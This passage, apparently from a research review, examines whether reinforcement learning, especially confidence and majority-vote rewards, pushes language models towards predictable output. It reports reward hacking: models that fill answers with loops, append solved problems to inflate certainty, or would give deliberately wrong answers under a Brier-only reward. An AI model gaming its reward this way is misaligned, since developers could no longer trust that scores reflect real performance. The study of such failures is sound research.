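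To compare whole answers, Li and colleagues gave the models 80 prompts and sampled 100 answers to each. They used stricter nucleus sampling for the base models, which made their range of phrases roughly match that of the RLHF models. In the RLHF models, the most common ten-token phrase for a prompt appeared in an average of 60% of the answers, and about a quarter of the answers shared a phrase of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence.

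They lined the answers up with software that biologists use to compare genetic sequences, then looked for passages of at least 30 characters that appeared at the same point in at least 20% of the answers. For a prompt about the differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all the RLHF answers shared several of these "anchor spans" in the same order, with more varied text in between. The base model's answers had no such shared structure. The overlap was greatest near the beginning and end, so answers that had diverged tended to become similar again.

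Li and colleagues see the anchor spans as an implicit blueprint that lets a model keep a long answer coherent. But the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning produced the spans, because the RLHF models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, which was the main cause of narrowing in the pipeline that Yang and colleagues studied.

### Does an agent need to predict itself?

Li and colleagues argue that an agent must make its future actions "largely predictable to its current self" to work towards a distant goal. They add that a model with limited capacity can't both do this and represent the full uncertainty of human writing. Their argument starts from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the best reward an agent can expect from it onwards. An agent that can choose what happens next gets the highest value among the possible next situations, which is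 always at least as large as the average value it gets if chance decides.

The inequality is correct, but the benefit comes from avoiding bad situations. Suppose an agent could end up in one of three situations, with values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2.

| How the agent reaches the next situation | Average value | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| At random among all three | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| At random between the two good ones | 0.90 | 0.69 |
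| Always the same good one | 0.90 | 0 |

Ruling out the bad situation raises the average value from 0.67 to 0.90. Giving up the choice between the two good ones does not raise it further, so the argument supports only as much predictability as is needed to avoid failure.

A language model also needs to forecast its own choices less than the argument suggests, because the text it has already written is part of its input. If it begins a comparison of Python and JavaScript with typing instead of speed, it can take that into account when writing the next paragraph. Forecasting matters more when an early choice commits the model to something it hasn't yet worked out, such as a promise to give five reasons. Even then, it only has to predict that it can find five good reasons, not which ones they will be.

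The self-predictability claim is more convincing for a model that can't handle every branch equally well. As Dymetman's example shows, a limited model may do better by giving up variety it can't manage. Li and colleagues suggest something similar when they say that anchor spans keep the chance of success from falling below a certain level, because they return the model to text that has earned a high reward before. A more capable model could keep more branches open without losing reward. On this account, predictability is still only a means to reward, and the model should need less of it as it improves.

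### Evidence from reasoning models and agents

Yang and colleagues, including Ari Holtzman, who also co-wrote *Predicting vs. Acting*, found a similar narrowing in reasoning models. They compared Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with ordinary instruction-tuned Llama models on exam questions. The reasoning models had a lower branching factor at every length, even at the start of an answer, so their longer answers don't explain the difference. Their accuracy also varied less between repeated samples. However, the reasoning models learned by imitating another model's text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding success.

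Yang and colleagues also cut off one reasoning model's answers after 25 or 200 tokens and sampled new endings. Accuracy dropped sharply, which they took as a sign that the model had committed to a path. That conclusion is doubtful. If the sampling settings stay the same and nobody selects the openings, the new endings come from the same distribution as the originals and should succeed as often on average.

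Other recent work disputes the trade-off between acting and predicting. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) turns next-token prediction into a reinforcement learning task, in which the model reasons before it predicts each token. *RLP* (2025) rewards a model's reasoning for helping it predict the next token of existing text, and reports lower log loss than the base model on Wikipedia articles. So reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model worse at predicting human text, at least when the reward depends on predicting it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning to predict how an agent's surroundings would respond, and used that model to train agents effectively.

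In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents act better because they predict better. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to predict what it would observe after each action in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. In one version, they replaced each true observation with one from a different moment. In another, a coin flip decided the reward.

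| Training | Predictions correct | Tasks solved on one attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% | 56% |
| True observations | 57% | 37% | 84% |
| Mismatched observations | 27% | 35% | 83% |
| Coin-flip rewards | 53% | 30% | 87% |

The model became much better at the game whether its predictions improved or deteriorated. If there were a fixed trade-off between playing well and predicting well, the model trained on true observations shouldn't have improved at both. But the experiment concerns predictions of the game's responses, not of human writing or the model's own behaviour. Che and colleagues also found that training cut the share of steps the agent spent in repeated cycles of action and observation from 25% to between 2% and 6%. In this case, better performance meant less of one very predictable kind of behaviour.

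In *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that self-prediction is useful. They added a second objective to GRPO. After each successful attempt, the model also learned to forecast the next several actions it had taken, without seeing the observations in between. This improved overall results on five benchmarks, though not on one set of airline customer-service tasks. In a simulated science environment, the model learned up to twice as efficiently as with GRPO alone.

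Forecasting its own actions evidently helped the model learn to act. But Yu and colleagues had to add this objective because ordinary GRPO doesn't train a model to forecast its later actions. Even their version doesn't directly reward a model for acting predictably. The recorded actions stay fixed during each update, as documents do in pretraining, so the model can lower its forecasting loss only by forecasting those actions better. Learning to imitate the recorded actions might still narrow the model's behaviour over repeated rounds.

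A model's low surprise at its own text also doesn't show that it can say what it will do. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to forecast their own behaviour in evaluations. Even when they saw the exact questions, the correlation between forecast and behaviour was only 0.24. It was 0.19 when they saw a record of their past results instead, and 0.28 when a different model used the same record to forecast their behaviour. If agents needed to know their own future behaviour to succeed, current models should be better at this. They may predict their own behaviour in ways they can't express in words, but high confidence in the next token isn't enough to establish that.

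## What happens when reinforcement learning rewards confidence

A confidence reward favours predictable answers directly, whereas a reward for correct answers favours them only where predictability makes success more likely. Developers compute the confidence reward from the model's certainty, or from agreement among its samples, so they don't need the right answers. This saves the cost of collecting them and allows training on problems that nobody has solved.

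### Rewarding certainty or agreement

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, introduced RENT, which rewards low token entropy. For an answer of T tokens,

reward = −(1/T) Σ H(pₜ),

where pₜ is the model's next-token distribution at step t. EM-RL, one of several related methods in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), also lowers entropy without labelled data.

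Intuitor, a method from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, uses a different measure called self-certainty:

self-certainty = (1/T) Σ KL(U‖pₜ),

where U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The two measures can disagree, even with only three tokens.

| Next-token probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Self-certainty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
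| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| 0.50, 0.499, 0.001 | 0.70 | 1.67 |

RENT gives a higher reward to the first distribution and Intuitor to the second, which leaves two tokens almost equally likely. Self-certainty rises steeply as a token's probability approaches zero, but this doesn't always make the next token easier to predict.

*TTRL* (2025) rewards agreement instead. The model answers a question several times, and each answer earns a reward if it matches the most common one, regardless of wording. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) describes a graded version, in which an answer's reward is the share of samples with the same meaning.

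All three kinds of reward can teach a model to steer towards predictable text. In the two-token example, the average entropy per token is 0.5 bits for a text that begins with A and 2 bits for one that begins with B. RENT's reward is therefore higher for A, and training makes A more probable solely because its ending is easier to predict. Majority voting has the same effect if the second token is the answer, since A's ending appears in half of the samples and each of B's endings in about 6%. Neither pretraining nor a reward for success would favour A if all the endings were equally good.

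### Early gains

Confidence rewards can improve accuracy, at least at first. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared several rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using five tests of mathematics and science. The hardest for this model was AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems in the version they used.

| Reward | Average of five tests | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.2% | 11.0% |
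| Correct answer format only | 52.8% | 15.6% |
| Random | 52.8% | 15.6% |
| Intuitor | 55.5% | 20.0% |
| TTRL | 55.9% | 17.2% |
| RENT | 57.7% | 27.0% |

Rewarding the model for formatting its answers correctly produced a gain about a third as large as RENT's. RENT's lead over TTRL comes entirely from AIME, and without that test their averages are almost equal. For all but one test, the researchers trained the model on the test questions, though without the answers.

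Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems. Intuitor raised its score on a standard mathematics test from 54.4% to 61.2%, not far below the 63.6% that GRPO reached using the correct answers for training. On a programming test, Intuitor raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO lowered it slightly to 8.5%.

These gains depend on a link between confidence and correctness. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that low entropy was much more strongly associated with accuracy near the end of a response than near the beginning. The entropy of the final answer's tokens was a poor predictor of accuracy. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that rewarding confidence can also reinforce mistakes that many of a model's samples share.

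### Sharpening what the model already does

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all of these rewards sharpen the model's starting distribution, which means that they make its likely answers even likelier. Their main proof concerns majority voting with a KL penalty of strength β. If the most common answer has a probability p, the best policy for one round of voting gives it a probability of

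p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Suppose β is 1 and a model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35%, and other answers 25%. The wrong answer wins the vote, and its probability rises to 64% after one round, 83% after two and 97% after four. By then the right answer has fallen below 2%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle and proposes breaking it by checking answers with an external tool.

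In real training, each round moves the model only part of the way to the best policy, so the change is slower. The proof also assumes that the same answer keeps winning the majority vote. In the limit, the model always gives that answer, but the different solutions that lead to it keep their original proportions relative to each other. Majority voting can therefore remove all disagreement about the answer without making the wording predictable.

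He et al. tested the sharpening account by training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 mathematics problems with an entropy-based reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its most likely answer, and whether that answer was right did not change. Of the other three answers, two went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong.

Sharpening a model on one problem can still help it with another. The researchers trained the model on six problems for which the highest-scoring sample was usually wrong, and its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. But these were the same two problems that had improved in the earlier experiment, so they were unusually likely to benefit.

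### Rise, then fall

With a larger training set, the early gains don't last. In a second experiment, He and colleagues trained the same model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using majority voting as the reward. On three sets of competition problems, it at first matched or beat a model trained with the correct answers. Later the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model gave the same wrong answers more and more consistently.

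The researchers varied four training settings across five confidence rewards, and nearly every combination eventually made the model worse. With the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

How soon a model collapses depends heavily on the starting model. Under settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models took between 14 and 195 steps to collapse. Those that lasted longer also tended to improve more under ordinary reinforcement learning, so He and colleagues suggest using the number of steps before collapse to choose which model to train, since this test takes little compute.

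Small training sets seem to prevent collapse. With 32 or 128 problems, the model stayed stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more it began to exploit the reward. The model improved on competition problems even when the majority answer was wrong on almost all of 32 training problems. He et al. think a small set changes how the model treats those problems without changing its general behaviour much. RENT's gains on AIME came from training on only 30 problems, so they are weak evidence about long training on large collections.

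The order of training matters too. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), minimising entropy after reinforcement learning steadily reduced accuracy on four mathematics tests, whereas reinforcement learning after entropy minimisation improved accuracy. Zhao and colleagues got better results from one pass of Intuitor followed by one of ordinary GRPO than from two passes of GRPO (67.2% against 64.4% on the standard mathematics test). If reinforcement learning has already narrowed a model's outputs, further sharpening may do little except make the model overconfident.

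### What collapsed models write

The failures differ because each reward has its own shortcut. He and colleagues compared five rewards on the same model and problems.

| Reward | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | Answers become too short |
| Average token entropy, or average log-probability | Answers fill up with repetition |
| Self-certainty | Accuracy declines gradually |
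| Majority voting | Accuracy declines gradually |

Answers become too short because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer, which is also why a wide beam search can return no text.

Averaging over tokens creates the opposite incentive. Suppose an answer of 100 tokens has an average entropy of 0.3 nats. If the model then adds 400 tokens of a loop at 0.003 nats each, the average falls to about 0.06 nats. The loop adds nothing to the answer but makes the reward much higher. Loops in a base model come from the decoding rule and a learned tendency to copy, but here training rewards the model for starting one.

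Zhao and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already repeated itself often, with an entropy reward. After a few updates, it produced the same character for every prompt. The larger Qwen2.5-3B at first improved about as much with the entropy reward as with self-certainty, but then got steadily worse and wrote longer answers.

In *Two is better than one* (2026), however, training with self-certainty alone reduced the output to templates of about 100 tokens regardless of the question, with an entropy between 0.03 and 0.17. The paper's method combines self-certainty with voting and restrains the updates that lower entropy most.

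### Certainty as a target and as a weight

Developers can train a model on its own certainty in two ways. They can adjust the parameters directly to raise self-certainty on text the model has written. Training can then raise self-certainty by sharpening every next-token distribution, whether or not the answer is good. Intuitor instead compares several answers to the same question by self-certainty, and makes the answers with higher self-certainty more probable.

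For example, answers with self-certainty scores of 10, 11 and 12 get advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22 under GRPO. If the model became equally more certain about all three and the scores rose to 20, 21 and 22, the advantages would be the same, because they depend only on the differences between the scores. GRPO therefore gives the model no extra incentive to become equally more certain about every answer.

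When Zhao and colleagues optimised self-certainty directly, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed. Intuitor, which uses GRPO's weighting, remained stable over the same period. But the weighting can't be the whole explanation, because the entropy reward that led to the single repeated character used it too. Zhao and colleagues' main runs with small models were also short, at 58 updates. In longer runs by He and colleagues, accuracy declined with the weighted form of self-certainty.

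Which model calculates the certainty also matters. Intuitor normally takes the scores from the model in training, so the scores change as the model does. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues took them from a frozen copy of the original model instead. After about 100 updates, the model in training had learned to add an already solved problem after its answer. This raised its average certainty, but its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed.

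The model may already have had a habit of adding problems, which the reward then strengthened because it produced predictable text. When Zhao and colleagues moved to a 7-billion-parameter model, they noticed that even before any Intuitor training, it often went on to an unrelated problem after finishing the first. They also report that training on incomplete questions can make a model more confident in writing its own problem-like text than in answering.

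### Rewarding accurate confidence

A reward can depend on confidence without favouring high confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state how likely its answer was to be right. They rewarded it for being right and for being well calibrated, meaning that, for example, answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected Brier score is

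p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

A lower Brier score is better. For a given answer, the expected score is lowest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. That lowest score is p(1 − p), which is zero when p is either 0 or 1. If the reward depended only on the Brier score, a model that wasn't certain of a right answer would therefore do best by giving one it knew to be wrong, with a stated confidence of zero.

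Adding a reward of 1 for a right answer fixes this. The expected reward at the best confidence becomes

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This always increases with p, so the answer most likely to be right earns the most.

| Answer | Chance of being right | Brier score only | Correctness reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately wrong | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Less likely candidate | 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Likeliest candidate | 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 |

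The same fix doesn't work with a logarithmic score, which has no upper limit on its penalty. With a correctness reward of 1, any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right would earn less than a deliberately wrong one. Tan, Lin and Motani (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this kind of exploit "confidence reward hacking". They find that it can arise on practical datasets and give methods for building rewards that prevent it. *RL-ARC* (2026) still combines correctness with the Brier score.

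Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, with questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% with a reward for correctness alone. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other datasets the gap was still large at 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained only for correctness.

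The combined reward can still favour predictable success when the model chooses how to work, a choice the proof doesn't cover because it compares only finished answers. Suppose one method succeeds 45% of the time and lets the model check afterwards whether it worked, while another succeeds 50% of the time but gives no way to tell. The first method gets an average reward of 0.45, because the model can always correctly state a confidence of 1 or 0. The second gets only 0.5², or 0.25. Training could therefore favour the less accurate method because it lets the model know whether its answer is right. That knowledge is often useful, and the answers themselves could be as varied as before.

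### Agents that avoid surprise

Researchers have trained agents outside language to make their surroundings predictable. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, used video games and simulated robots. At each step the agent receives

reward = ln p(s),

where s is the new state of its surroundings and p is a probability model fitted to the states it has met so far in the same episode. Familiar states therefore earn more.

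Because training maximises the total reward over the episode, the agent can accept some surprise now to avoid more later. Suppose each step outdoors produces 1.39 nats of surprise. Reaching a shelter takes three steps at 4 nats each, and each step inside adds only 0.1. The shelter is the better choice if the agent can spend at least seven steps there.

The agents learned useful skills without any reward for the task. In Tetris, a crowded board keeps producing unfamiliar patterns, so the agent learned to clear rows and eventually played without losing. In a Doom level, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid that started out sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge, while agents rewarded for novelty jumped off.

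The clearest case of accepting early surprise came from a maze called HauntedHouse. Enemies chase the agent but can't enter a safe room, which is behind doors that change position each episode. With an extra reward for exploration, the agent learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise at first and much less once it was inside. Without that reward, it never reached the room.

Berseth and colleagues chose environments that change on their own. They expected the method to do poorly on most Atari games, since an agent in a static world can avoid surprise by doing very little, as in the dark-room problem. The result also depends on the probability model. When they gave it some examples of Tetris boards with a box or checkerboard pattern, the agent arranged its pieces to resemble them.

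*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added the same reward to the main reward in a simulation of energy pricing, which made energy use more consistent. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) instead applies self-certainty to a robot's choice of action. This rewards the robot for choosing decisively and only indirectly affects how predictable its surroundings are.

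### Do any of these systems prefer predictability?

The four tests for a preference give different results for the language models and the surprise-minimising agents.

| Test | Language models with confidence rewards | Surprise-minimising agents |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a cost | Accuracy falls as certainty rises | Accept early surprise to reduce the total |
| Changing the surroundings | Change only their own text | Clear rows in Tetris and find the safe room |
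| Finding new means | Add a solved problem, perhaps from an existing habit | Find doors in new positions, but training included such changes |
| Unfamiliar tasks | Sharpening affects new problems, but no study tested choices | No test outside the training environment |

The language models' loss of accuracy is weak evidence that they prefer predictable behaviour. The reward did not depend on accuracy, so training never required them to weigh it against certainty. Writing one character in reply to every prompt also looks more like a malfunction than a choice. Confidence rewards favour steering towards predictable text, but a model can learn which tokens usually come before such text without estimating how predictable each continuation would be.

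The case for a preference is stronger for the Tetris and Doom agents, which come close to meeting the stricter definition of desire. They used a form of Q-learning with familiarity as the reward, so the value they estimated for each action was a forecast of how familiar the coming states would be, and they acted on those forecasts. However, in the experiments that rewarded only familiarity, the agents had no competing goal to give up. When researchers added a task reward, they mostly chose tasks in which avoiding surprise helped.

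None of these studies gave a trained system an unfamiliar choice between a predictable option and a more successful one, and nobody seems to have run that test on a language model trained with a confidence reward. Researchers could offer such a model the steady and varied tools and state the odds in the prompt. They would need a version from before its collapse, because a model that only repeats itself can't make a meaningful choice.

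They would also need a second model trained to give right answers, with its entropy lowered to the same level. If both models chose the more successful tool, the confidence reward would probably have affected only how the first model writes. If only the model trained on confidence consistently chose the steady tool, that would be evidence that the reward had created a preference that carries over to new choices.
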